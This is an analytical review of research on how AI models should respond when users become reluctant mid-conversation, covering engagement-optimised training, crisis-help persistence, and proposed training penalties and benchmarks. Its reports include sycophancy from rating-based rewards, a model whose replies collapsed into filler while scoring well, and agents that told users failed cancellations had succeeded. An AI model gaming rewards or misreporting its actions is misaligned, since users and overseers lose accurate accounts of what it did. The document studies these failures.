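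An assistant should make the same allowance, though it can still check that she has understood, because her "okay" might mean only that she heard the question. The language barrier also justifies holding the man back from Mill's bridge. The assistant could offer to continue in her first language or ask a simpler question, such as "Send it today?" If she speaks fluently about everything except the decision, or hesitates just as much in her first language, the pause is better evidence of reluctance. The assistant should judge her fluency by how she uses the language, not by her name or accent.

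Before a half-hour of Spanish practice, another user writes, "I'll want to stop after ten minutes. Don't let me quit." Ten minutes later she types, "ugh, I'm done." Pushing her once isn't paternalistic, since she asked for it. The assistant could reasonably reply, "You wanted me to push you. Five more minutes?" If she answers "no, really, stop", the assistant should stop.

Philosophers call such requests Ulysses contracts, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens. On Feinberg's view, a person may bind her later self, which seems to favor holding her to the lesson. Burcher (2012), in *The Ulysses contract in obstetrics*, argues instead that a woman's clear choices during labor should take precedence over her birth plan, even though labor can make it harder for her to decide and communicate. In psychiatry, some patients ask in advance for treatment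 they expect to refuse when ill. Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues (2023), in *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice*, reviewed 50 articles for and against such directives. They call for informed consent, an assessment of the patient's capacity, help with drafting and independent review.

A chat message has none of those safeguards, so it can't justify much more than a nudge, though its wording can change how much it justifies. If she wrote "ask me twice, whatever I say", she agreed to a second push. If she has since hurt her wrist or had bad news, she may not have had that situation in mind, and even the first push could be wrong. The assistant also shouldn't treat her request as a reason to keep her in some other conversation.

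An anxious approval is harder to judge. Suppose the woman with the resignation email writes, "Send it. I feel sick. Just send it." Fear is normal before a big decision, and she has given the instruction twice. If she has already read the draft and knows who will receive it, the assistant should send it, perhaps with a kind word. If she hasn't, one factual question is enough: "This goes to Dana today. Send?" If she added, "he's standing here and won't leave until I do," her choice might be coerced, and the assistant would have a much better reason to hold the email and ask whether she is safe. It would also have reason to hold the email if she were too panicked to follow the question, but not if she were only anxious about the meeting that will follow.

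### When users stop reading the question

Check-ins protect people only if they think about their answers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of whole plans. Most individual requests were probably harmless, which would partly explain the high approval rate.

Anthropic paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. During each session, one approval request contained a clearly dangerous command, which would never actually run. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for a feature that replaces most of these requests. The testers also had none of their own work at stake, and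 people might be more careful with their own files, but the drop over a session is hard to dismiss.

In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 users said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 had clicked "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. Such clicks are poor evidence of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* makes the same point about repeated approvals, which may reflect fatigue or pressure to finish. If a user has instantly approved 50 requests, the assistant shouldn't treat the next instant yes as a considered decision. An approval deserves more weight if the user first edited the draft or changed the recipient.

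Asking more often would make this worse. The user can instead set a boundary once, such as allowing emails to colleagues only, so that the assistant asks only about steps outside it. *Options, Not Clicks* tested such a system, and people gave limited permissions 3.5 times as often as with the ordinary version. An automatic block on dangerous actions can also help without taking the decision away from the user. For example, Anthropic's system refuses to send secrets outside, but a user can switch it off or run the command herself.

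### When a user in crisis declines help

The case for persistence is strongest when a user has thoughts of suicide and doesn't want outside help. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations across 17 chatbots. In each, a simulated user disclosed such thoughts at one of three levels of severity. Whenever the chatbot recommended a person or service, the user declined, up to ten times. The user then changed the subject to medieval history.

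The chatbots recommended outside help in every conversation, nearly always in the first reply, but differed greatly in how long they persisted after being refused. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 kept recommending it through 0.01 of ten refusals, and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94. In all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one persisted less. The average fell by about half in OpenAI's two pairs, while the Claude models had already been close to zero.

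A model could stop recommending help and still keep raising the matter. Opus 5.5 asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply after a refusal, and in 76% of its conversations it mentioned outside help again after the change of subject. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which almost never stopped recommending help, asked about safety in only 2% of its replies after a refusal.

Neither pattern is good care. A user who declines a helpline has declined only one kind of help, and she may still want to talk and may still be in danger. Nepal and colleagues note that people with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help, so a refusal may reflect how unwell the user is. Chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. Gatekeeper training, by contrast, teaches members of the public to connect someone at risk of suicide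 with other people who can help.

The user knows about the helpline after the first reply, so recommending it a tenth time tells her nothing new. She may also conclude that the chatbot isn't listening and leave, and then it can't help her.

Only 173 of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help (2.0%) asked what was keeping the user from seeking it. The answer would show whether the user is refusing because of a mistake, a practical obstacle or a preference, which is what a soft paternalist would want to know. A user who has no phone needs a different service, and one who fears that a call will bring the police may need information. Someone who wants company for the evening isn't mistaken about anything, though she may still be willing to have a friend come over.

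Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (2019), tested a way of responding to reluctance on Koko, a peer-support app. Software identified 1,580 users who might be in crisis. The app gave all of them a list of services and asked half how likely they were to use it. Those who said they weren't very likely to could choose from a menu of common reasons and read a short answer to each. The most common reason was that they just wanted to chat (53.1%), followed by not wanting anyone to call the police (42.5%). The app responded to the concern about police by explaining that fewer than 1% of calls lead to an emergency visit.

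Hours later, 48.9% of this group said they had used a service, compared with 39.8% of the others. But only 41% of participants answered the follow-up, the results are self-reported, and one of the researchers had co-founded Koko. Jaroszewski and colleagues also chose not to challenge people who believed they weren't in danger and could cope alone, because the app couldn't tell whether they were wrong and contradicting them might have put them off seeking help.

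A later trial was less encouraging. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, asked reluctant visitors to a Dutch helpline's website why they might not want to talk to a counselor. Half then got a message tailored to their reason, and half got general advice. Among those who finished, 33.1% of the tailored group and 35.7% of the general-advice group followed the link to the helpline, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The tailored message did slightly raise how likely people said they were to make contact later. Since both groups gave their reasons, the trial can't show whether asking for them helped.

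The audit also can't show how much persistence helps. Its user was a script, so nobody could accept help, feel understood or give up on the conversation. The script kept refusing in the same words, so even a good question about barriers would have received another refusal. Nepal and colleagues didn't grade the replies as right or wrong, and they leave open how persistent a chatbot should be. They also tested the models without the extra instructions that consumer apps may add.

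Until there is better evidence, the most defensible response is to accept that the user doesn't want that service now, but keep talking and paying attention to her safety. The chatbot can gently ask what makes other help difficult, and return to the subject when she gives an opening or the danger seems greater. It should also tell her that it can't replace a person. This is more persistence than a user's refusal would normally justify. Feinberg's standard allows it because the possible harm is irreversible and she may be in no state to weigh it, and Arneson's argument allows it because a question interferes with her so little. Another reason, which Dworkin mentions, is that people who know they are prone to depression might agree in advance to a short intervention of this kind.

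### Explicit words or cues?

People who want models to act only on explicit words have a good case. Users can predict such a model because they know which messages will change what it does. It doesn't need to guess at anyone's feelings, and it won't treat someone as doubtful because she is shy or writing in her third language. As the earlier detector example showed, most flags for reluctance can be wrong even when the detector is fairly accurate. Acting only on explicit words also prevents a company from citing a user's supposed hidden wish to justify keeping her in a conversation. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training models from a written specification, reflects the same attitude in its principle that a model should explain any risks the user may have missed and then respect her choice, since she has to live with the result.

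The main problem with this view is that people often refuse without saying no. A model that waited for "stop" would ignore "let me sleep on it", and users who find it hard to refuse bluntly would lose the most. The rule also makes it easy for a company to keep people talking by counting only a few set phrases as refusals. Its defenders could rightly reply that "let me sleep on it" is explicit enough, but then the model has to interpret what people mean, which makes the rule less predictable.

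The case for acting on cues is clearest when someone can't easily put her wishes into words. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Combodied Agents*, give the example of an older person who misses a dose of medicine. She may be confused or suffering side effects, or she may have forgotten or decided not to take it. A system that waits for her to explain will just send another reminder. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) adds that complying with a vulnerable person's request without question can mean giving up a duty of care, although overriding it undermines her autonomy.

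But the missed dose is also a good reason for restraint, because it doesn't show which explanation is true. It justifies asking her why she missed it, but not hiding the pills in her food. To judge the reason more accurately without asking, a system would need to watch her more closely, which she may not want. Ding and colleagues would require such systems to get consent, take reversible actions and let people correct the systems' inferences about them.

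The two sides disagree less if the assistant treats a cue as a possible reason to check or wait, but not as permission to do something the user has refused or as grounds to cancel an instruction she has clearly confirmed. If she answers "yes, I'm nervous, send it", asking again because she sounds nervous would be paternalistic. Strict defenders of explicit words will still object that the assistant shouldn't have asked her the first time.

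## How could a model be trained to respond well?

Companies train a chat model in stages. The model first learns to predict text, then to imitate good replies written by people or other models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, the company rates them using reward signals, and an update makes highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025).

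In preference training, a person or a program picks the better of two replies, and the model is trained to make that reply more likely relative to the other. Suppose a user is asked about sending her resignation email and answers "I guess... yeah, maybe that's fine." The preferred reply could be "Send it now, or leave it in your drafts?" and the rejected one "Sent!" After enough pairs like this, the model should also ask in similar situations that the pairs didn't cover.

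With either method, the model moves toward whatever scores well, whether or not the score measures what the developer cares about.

### When staying counts as success

Suppose a company counts a reply as good if the user answers it. A user writes "ok, I should go", the assistant asks one more question, and she answers because ignoring it would feel rude. The company counts that question as a success, but it would have counted a goodbye as a failure because she would have left without answering.

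Chai Research, which runs a companion app, has used a target like this. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a program to predict which chatbot messages were engaging. In the simplest version, a message counted as engaging if the user replied, so the last message of every conversation counted as unengaging, however good a farewell it was. The chatbot then wrote several replies, and the app sent the one with the highest predicted score. In live tests, this approach made conversations up to 70% longer and increased user retention by more than 30%.

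The study by Irvine and colleagues is good evidence that choosing chatbot responses that users are likely to answer lengthens conversations. The experiment with the companion chatbot Jessie showed that some people answer a manipulative farewell out of politeness. The two results suggest that a model trained to keep users replying would learn to exploit polite users. This is an inference, because Irvine and colleagues only chose among the chatbot's responses and didn't retrain it, and they didn't separate polite answers from eager ones.

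Other measures of engagement have the same weakness. *Broaden your SCOPE! Efficient Multi-turn Conversation Planning for LLMs with Semantic Space* (2025) uses the total length of the person's replies as a reward, partly because many companies charge by the token. Under this measure, three paragraphs from a user explaining why she has to leave would earn a high reward. In the chat logs behind *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. This is only a correlation, but it suggests one kind of behavior that rewarding length might encourage.

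In April 2025, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used to train an update to GPT-4o. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release. The company thinks the ratings and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited this behavior.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that people in a trial preferred one version of ChatGPT and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to keep conversations going, but OpenAI released it anyway. In this account, OpenAI used the return rate to help choose between finished versions, not as a training reward. A few months later, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) stated that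 the company cares more about whether users do what they came for than about how much time they spend, though it still tracks whether they return.

Rewarding a model for users' approval can also make it end conversations too soon. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's chatbot partly on heart reactions, which people often leave at the end of a chat. The most strongly optimized version received 28% more hearts, but it also used the word "bye" in 2.8% of its messages, up from 0.72%, and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one example, a model trained this way replied to a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. Such a model would do well on a test of whether it lets people leave, because the test wouldn't measure whether it ends conversations that users want to continue.

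### Penalizing signs of disengagement

A company could instead penalize signs that users have lost interest, as Slingshot AI has done with Ash, its mental health support chatbot. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues trained a program to predict how users would behave after each of Ash's replies (*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, 2026). They combined 26 of its predictions into one score that rewards insight, agreement, appreciation and returning within a week, and penalizes requests to change the subject, abandoned sessions and minimal replies such as "yeah I guess".

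They first tried simpler scores on simulated users. Rewarding only long user messages increased signs of distress and led users to ruminate. Rewarding only agreement produced more agreement and fewer signs of distress, but users also wrote less, so they were probably just disclosing less.

The company then spent three weeks comparing a model trained on the combined score with the existing model, with about 6,700 real users in each group. The share who returned within seven days was 2.6 percentage points higher with the new model. Sessions were 19% shorter, so a reward for returning doesn't have to make each chat longer. Minimal replies fell from 10.7% to 9.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

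Even a clear drop in hesitant replies like "yeah I guess" would be hard to interpret. A chatbot could cause it by moving off subjects the user dislikes, which would be an improvement, or by asking leading questions that make a firm yes easier to give. Training would reward both equally, because the penalty is for hesitant replies, not for ignoring them.

### Learning from complaints

People also give feedback in ordinary messages, as when someone asks for a chart and then writes, "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labeled every user message after the first in 109 real conversations. More than half of the messages at later turns contained feedback, most of it negative. The categories were praise, rephrasing a request, pointing out an error (with or without a correction) and asking for missing information.

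To test whether users' complaints could help improve a model, researchers had GPT-4o-mini write new replies to replace ones that had drawn complaints. It wrote some from the original request alone and others from both the request and the complaint. The researchers then trained two small models to imitate the new replies. Including the complaint improved scores in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, but lowered them in all four on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests.

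One explanation they offer is that WildBench requests are already clear, and that training a model to infer unspoken wishes may make it follow clear instructions less closely. If that is right, a model trained to detect unspoken reluctance might also start to see doubt in clear instructions such as "Yes, send it now."

Praise wasn't a safe signal either. Some users praised a model for answering requests it should have refused.

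*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes more direct use of complaints. In its data, about 12% of conversations contained signs of dissatisfaction and only 5% contained signs of satisfaction. The method builds preference pairs in which the rejected reply is one that a user disliked. The model being trained writes the preferred reply after receiving the user's complaint and an instruction to improve. The researchers train the model on these pairs, have the updated model write new preferred replies, and repeat.

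This worked better, raising a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the WildBench benchmark from 48.7 to 51.7 and its win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 37.7% to 46.6%. DRIFT contrasts a bad reply with a new one, whereas Liu, Zhang and Choi had models imitate new replies, but the two studies also used different models and data. DRIFT assumes, without checking each pair, that the new reply is better than the one the user disliked.

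Both studies use signals about the quality of an answer rather than the user's willingness to continue. If the woman with the resignation email wrote, "This is perfect, thank you. I'll sit with it," and the assistant then sent the email, her message would contain no negative feedback about that action. Someone who closes the window without complaining also leaves no correction for the model to learn from.

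### Training with clients who resist

Simulated users can supply reluctance that chat logs don't label, but they tend to be too agreeable. Qin, Zhao and colleagues (*When Clients Stop Following*, 2026) point out that simulated counseling clients often stop resisting after a few turns, which makes almost any counselor look effective. The researchers built a client simulator that keeps resistance in the conversation. Before each reply, it checks whether the counselor's remark touches on one of the client's painful beliefs. If the remark confirms what the client feared, the client becomes defensive or avoids the subject. Otherwise, the client generally cooperates.

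The STREAMS counselor has two parts. One model chooses from 15 strategies, such as clarifying, reassuring or confronting, and another writes a reply that follows the chosen strategy. Both were first trained on 2,000 dialogues written by GPT-5.4. In a version called STREAMS-RL, the model that chooses strategies was then trained further with the simulated clients. It was rewarded when the client's emotional state improved and when the session moved through its planned stages, and penalized for straying from the current stage. A separate program checked the emotion scores to make them harder to game.

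Four licensed therapists rated the results on five-point scales. STREAMS-RL scored 4.23 for how well its strategies suited the client's resistance, compared with 3.27 for the version without reinforcement learning. It scored lower, at 3.51, for moving the session forward, and the researchers suspect it had become rigid. When they kept its strategies but had GPT-5.4 write the replies, that score rose to 4.05.

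Qin and colleagues warn that automated judges may favor smooth dialogues over ones that deal with resistance. Their judge, DeepSeek-v3.2, scored GPT-5.4 higher than STREAMS-RL on therapy skills (9.33 against 7.87). General-purpose models mostly responded to resistant clients with information and safe questions, which kept the clients cooperative without addressing why they resisted. The warning is plausible, but the therapists didn't rate any general-purpose model working alone, so their ratings can't show that the judge was wrong about those models.

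Training for an assistant should use the simulator but not the reward for moving through planned stages. A counselor has agreed to help the client through a difficult subject, so avoiding it can be a failure. But if a user would rather not discuss her father's diagnosis, that reward would train the assistant to treat her reluctance as an obstacle. Qin and colleagues also acknowledge that the simulator may not cover passive withdrawal.

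### A training proposal

The proposal below combines matched dialogues, simulated users with a hidden level of willingness, penalties for specific mistakes, and labels from real speakers. It is untested as a whole.

Each simulated user would have a private setting, such as "80% willing to resign, 20% willing to send the email today", and a habit of speech, such as hedging about everything. The assistant would see only the user's messages. Afterward, the training software would compare what the assistant did with what the user wanted. This would avoid the problem with penalizing "yeah I guess", because sending the email would count as a mistake if a leading question got a firm yes from a user whose willingness was still low.

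The simulated users could easily become caricatures. If every reluctant user writes "I guess", the assistant will learn to react to that phrase and miss "let me sleep on it". The assistant can also learn to exploit flaws in the simulator. One model that Zhu and colleagues trained scored well on predicted retention even though its replies had collapsed into a repeated filler word. They found this by reading the dialogues, so a developer would need people to read them too. The developer would also need to test separately how closely the simulated users resemble real ones.

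Training on matched dialogues would discourage the assistant from reacting to set phrases. For example, two conversations could end with the same words, "I guess... yeah, maybe that's fine." In one, the user has hedged all afternoon and has already signed a contract for a new job. In the other, the user was brisk until she learned that she must give a month's notice. The first user is willing and the second is reluctant, so an assistant that responds only to the last message will often misread one of them.

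Some pairs of conversations should be identical except for the user's hidden willingness. No model could tell these apart, so it can only weigh the chance of reluctance against the harm of a mistake. Without such pairs, the assistant might learn that there is always a clue and become overconfident about reading people. Other pairs could contain accidental clues. If the reluctant users happen to write shorter messages, the assistant may learn to treat brevity as reluctance, so the developer should check for such differences before training.

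For the resignation email, the penalties could use the values from the earlier decision rule, with one added for pursuit:

| What the assistant does | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Sends the email when the user is unwilling (a miss) | 100 |
| Leaves it unsent when she wants it sent (a false alarm) | 10 |
| Tries to change her mind after she shows reluctance (pursuit) | 20 |
| Asks her a question | 2 |

The penalty for pursuit should apply even when the user gives in. Otherwise, the assistant could be rewarded for wearing people down. But the penalty shouldn't cover every later remark, or the assistant might learn not to answer "wait, today?" or correct a factual mistake. It could also learn to end conversations early, as Meta's chatbot did, unless training also penalizes abandoning a willing user.

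The penalty for asking a question needs the most care. Suppose a conversation includes 19 small edits, each with a 10% chance that the user would object and a harm of 1 if she does, followed by an email with a 30% chance that she is reluctant. If questions carried no penalty and users always answered honestly, the expected total penalty would be 0 for asking at every turn and 1.9 for asking only about the email, so the assistant would learn to ask at every turn. With a penalty of 2 points per question, the totals would be 40 and 3.9.

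A large penalty for asking questions creates a different problem. Leaving the email unsent has an expected penalty of 7, as in the earlier rule. If the penalty for a question were 8, the assistant would learn to leave the email in the drafts and never ask. It might also find ways to ask without being penalized, such as ending every message with "Let me know if you'd rather wait." The scoring would have to count these as questions, and could increase the penalty with each repetition.

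To train on these scores, a developer could have the assistant write several replies at each turn, continue the conversation from each one, and make preference pairs from the best and worst replies. Zhu and colleagues made their pairs in a similar way but used predicted scores. Reinforcement learning on the same target took about 17 times as much computing time as their best preference method, did no better on predicted retention, and more than doubled the length of the model's replies. These results are a reason to start with preference pairs. A voice assistant would also need suitable recordings, since training on telephone calls made one voice model more likely to interrupt during pauses.

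The labels should come from the speakers themselves. Volunteers would use an assistant for their own tasks and privately mark the points where they wanted to stop, slow down or change direction, and what they were reluctant about. The developer could use these labels to set how often simulated users hedge when they are willing and when they are reluctant, and to train the assistant directly.

People can mislabel their own reluctance. Someone who labels a conversation an hour later may wrongly remember having doubts because the result was bad. Labeling each message during the conversation may instead make people notice their doubts more than usual. People who volunteer to label their conversations may also be more patient with questions than other users. Some will not have known what they wanted, so the labels need an "undecided" option. Without one, the assistant would learn to treat people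 who are still making up their minds as though they had already decided.

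## How could the behavior be measured?

To find out whether such training worked, a developer would need a test in which users become reluctant partway through a conversation. Existing tests mostly cover related skills, such as asking useful questions and leaving decisions to the user.

### Tests of support for users' choices

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) measured six assistant behaviors that they think help people stay in control of their lives: asking clarifying questions, correcting misinformation, encouraging learning, leaving important decisions to the user, not manipulating the user's values, and keeping social boundaries, for example by declining to be the user's boyfriend.

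GPT-4.1 wrote the users' messages, and the researchers kept 500 for each behavior. OpenAI's o3 graded the replies, starting each at 10 points and deducting points for listed faults. If a student asked for guidance but not the answer, a reply that gave the answer lost seven points.

The 25 models, all released by August 2025, averaged 24% on asking clarifying questions, the lowest of the six categories, and 42% on avoiding value manipulation, the highest. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at respecting unusual values, such as a refusal to travel more than five miles from one's childhood home. The researchers later tested nine models from 2026 on a sample of 600 messages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 73%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 71%, and the other seven scored between 31% and 44%.

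To check o3's grades, the researchers had 468 people rate 900 of the replies. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, o3's agreement with the average human rating was 0.58, while a single person's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32. By that standard o3 was the better grader, but people evidently don't agree much about what supports a user's agency.

Almost none of this applies to a user who becomes reluctant partway through a conversation, because each test is a single message. The test of important decisions comes closest to the case of the woman with the resignation email, since its simulated users ask the assistant to make choices such as whether to change careers. It measures whether the assistant declines to choose for the user, but not how the assistant responds when the user later says "I guess." The researchers also tried a test in which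 a user asked for an edit, reversed it and asked for it again, but they dropped the test because they couldn't automate it realistically.

Another limitation of the test of clarifying questions is that every message in it lacks crucial information. A model that also asks questions when it already has everything it needs would therefore score no lower.

*SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) avoids that problem by counting necessary and unnecessary questions separately. In this test, an agent makes bookings for a simulated user on a simulated website. Each of the 192 situations has a standard version and nine variants that each change one thing. A hidden record lists the correct choice and the questions the agent needs to ask. A simple program that asks before every step gets every booking right but asks 2.12 unnecessary questions per booking. Another program also gets every booking right, without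 asking any unnecessary questions.

In one version, the agent has a stored note that the user is unsure about a requirement and wants to be asked before booking. Across 17 models with downloadable weights, the agents asked in only 46% of cases. An agent that doesn't check in when told to seems unlikely to do so after a hint.

Liu also had the agents cancel subscriptions on websites that offered a discount or a pause instead. When the user had ruled out such offers in advance, no agent accepted one in 1,343 attempts. Without that instruction, four models accepted a total of 168 offers. In 184 of 440 failed cancellations, the agent told the user that it had succeeded, so a test has to check what an agent did and not just what it reported.

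### Grading replies to resistance

*Multi-dimensional Assessment and Explainable Feedback for Counselor Responses to Client Resistance* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 3,836 replies that counselors gave immediately after a client resisted, all from real text counseling in China. Licensed counselors rated each reply on respect for the client's autonomy, alignment with the client's point of view, emotional understanding, and whether it gave the conversation a useful direction. A reply telling an overworked client that burning out would be irresponsible would get the lowest rating for autonomy.

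The raters agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 to 0.77. They found strong respect for autonomy in 13% of the replies and none in 15%. A small model trained on their ratings scored 77% to 81% on F1, a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms. The best general-purpose model on each quality scored between 45% and 59%, but the strongest ones tested, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024.

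The researchers then had 43 novice counselors revise their replies to resistant clients. The 22 who received the trained model's feedback improved more than the 21 who didn't. But the same model graded the revisions, so the counselors may partly have learned how to get higher scores from it.

This grading wouldn't transfer directly to an assistant. The researchers used an automatic detector to find the resistant messages, so the raters never judged replies to resistance that it missed. No client reported whether a reply felt respectful. The mark for direction, like the STREAMS reward for moving a session forward, would favor continuing with a subject that a user wants to leave.

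### Simulated users who resist

Large tests usually need simulated users, including some who resist. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, built ResistClient, a simulated counseling client that can resist in five ways. It can try to control the conversation, react emotionally, attack the counselor's competence, avoid the subject, or give brief, vague agreement without engaging. The researchers call this last form "compliant resistance", and it is the closest of the five to a user saying "I guess".

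The client simulator ResistClient was trained on 1,849 real counseling sessions, but a language model had rewritten most of them to add resistance. In new conversations, 61% of its replies were cooperative, compared with 88% for an older simulator that wasn't told to resist. Counselors rated its realism at 2.39 out of 3, compared with 2.01 for the best alternative. These ratings are evidence that it seems realistic to professionals, but the researchers didn't compare it with what real clients felt.

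When labeling the rewritten conversations, the language model often mislabeled ordinary agreement as compliant resistance, and its labels matched the counselors' with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.58. Kappa rose to 0.72 after the researchers added examples and narrowed the definition of compliant resistance to agreement that hinders what the counselor is trying to explore. Applied to an AI assistant, that definition would make reluctance depend on the assistant's goals instead of the user's wishes.

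*Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated smokers built from 83 profiles of people who had talked to the chatbot MIBot. At first, each simulated smoker can draw only on her background. Software gives her at most one new motive, obstacle or possible next step per turn, and only if the counselor asks for it at a suitable stage. She can end the session if the counselor keeps pushing for a commitment too early.

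A deliberately confrontational counselor got a commitment to change in 89% of sessions with an ordinary simulated client, but in none with the new client. MIBot's rate fell from 94% to 23%. The 89% rate shows that an ordinary simulated client can reveal little about a bad counselor. The drop to zero is weaker evidence about how real people would respond, because the researchers' rules make the new client refuse or argue back whenever the counselor is confrontational.

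They also compared the simulated smokers with transcripts of real smokers talking to MIBot. The new client stated facts that weren't in its visible profile in 47% of its turns, compared with 55% for the ordinary simulated client and 7% for real smokers.

### Separating noticing from intervening

Suppose model A checks in, waits or stops on 80% of turns where the user is reluctant and 10% of turns where the user is willing. Model B does so on 95% and 32% of these turns, respectively. Model B intervenes on more of the reluctant turns, but that could be because it detects reluctance better or because it intervenes more readily whether or not the user is reluctant.

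Signal detection theory separates these explanations. It treats the model as though it gave each turn a score for reluctance and intervened whenever the score passed a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is how far apart the scores of reluctant and willing turns are on average, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold. Both can be calculated from the hit rate (the share of reluctant turns on which the model intervenes) and the false-alarm rate (the share of willing turns on which it does):

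d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 10% becomes −1.28.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 10% | 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 | −½ × (0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22 |
| Model B | 95% | 32% | 1.64 + 0.47 = 2.11 | −½ × (1.64 − 0.47) = −0.59 |

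The two models are equally good at telling reluctant users from willing ones, but Model B has a lower threshold for intervening. Model A is cautious only about intervening, which makes it more likely to send an unwanted email.

A test that scored only hits would rank B above A, and it would give a perfect score to a model that interrupted every turn. The better threshold depends on the stakes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 turns are reluctant, and each intervention is a question that carries a 2-point penalty and always reveals what the user wants. Model A asks 135 questions and misses 10 reluctant turns, while B asks about 352 and misses two or three. If the penalty for a miss is 100 points, as with the resignation email, the total penalty is 1,270 for A and about 950 for B. If it is 10 points, the total is 370 for A and about 730 for B. A good model would therefore lower its threshold when more is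 at stake, and a test could check whether it does.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies these measures to when a model should act, and *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies them to refusals of unsafe requests. The second paper finds, as its title indicates, that a developer's instructions mainly change how readily models refuse. If the same is true of reluctance, telling an assistant to watch for hesitation would mostly make it ask more questions.

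The formulas assume that the scores of reluctant and willing turns are equally spread out. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found unequal spreads in every model it tested, though it studied how well models distinguish their own right answers from wrong ones. If the spreads are unequal, d′ can change when only the threshold has moved, so researchers should measure each model at several thresholds, perhaps by varying its instructions.

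### A proposed test

One possible design would combine features of these studies. Each item would be a conversation in which the user has agreed to something, with three versions of her next message. For the resignation email, they could be "Yes, send it", "I guess... yeah, maybe that's fine" and "No, don't send it today". The conversation before that message would be the same in all three versions, so any consistent difference in the assistant's behavior would come from her reply.

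The test items would range from font changes to deleted files, and would include painful topics, role-play and goodbyes. Some users would write very briefly, some would write in a second language, and some would hedge about everything, even when they were willing. A hidden record would list what each user wanted, and some users who gave a soft sign of hesitation would be willing.

The conversation should continue for at least five more turns, because a model may accept a refusal and return to the subject later. In some conversations, the user would change her mind again and write "ok, I've decided, send it". The assistant should then send the email as readily as if she had never hesitated.

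| Measure | What the researchers would count | How a model could score well on this measure alone |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | Doubtful steps taken with an unwilling user, without checking or waiting | Interrupt every turn |
| False alarms | Willing users whom the assistant questioned, delayed or stopped | Never intervene |
| Pursuit after a refusal | Later attempts to change the user's mind | End the conversation after any refusal |
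| Faithful enactment | Conversations whose outcome matched the user's final decision | Ask before every step |
| Check-ins | Questions the user had to answer, split into necessary and unnecessary | Never ask |

Researchers should report all five measures, since a model that games one will usually do badly on another. They should also count false alarms that led to a question separately from those that left a task undone, because an undone task usually does more harm.

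To measure whether a model faithfully carries out a user's decision, evaluators need to check the finished text as well as the action, because some of the models Yang tested changed the decision in the text they delivered. Some public complaints he collected describe the same problem in role-play, where the assistant wrote that the user's character stayed or consented after the user had decided the opposite.

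Researchers can check software logs to see whether the assistant sent an email or deleted a file. Deciding whether it kept pursuing a user who was pulling away takes more judgment. Automated judges sometimes disagreed with people about engagement hooks in the EUDAIMONIA tests, and they may also favor smooth dialogue. People should therefore grade a sample of the conversations without being told which model was used.

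### Knowing whether the person was reluctant

The hardest problem is getting a record of what the user thinks but hasn't said. A researcher can write one for a simulated user, but nobody has one for a real person who types "hm, okay".

Observers can read conversations and label which users seem reluctant. Trained observers often agree with one another, but they can share the same mistakes, and even a low error rate can distort the results when reluctance is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 users are reluctant, and observers correctly label 45 of them but also wrongly label 5% of the 950 willing users as reluctant. Only 45 of the roughly 92 users they labeled reluctant would actually be so. If a model were scored against those labels, it would appear to miss about half of the reluctant users even if it classified every user correctly.

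A speaker's own report is usually better evidence of how she felt than an observer's judgment, because she knows things no observer can. But it has the same weaknesses as self-reported training labels. Hindsight can distort a later report, and a question during the conversation can draw her attention to doubts.

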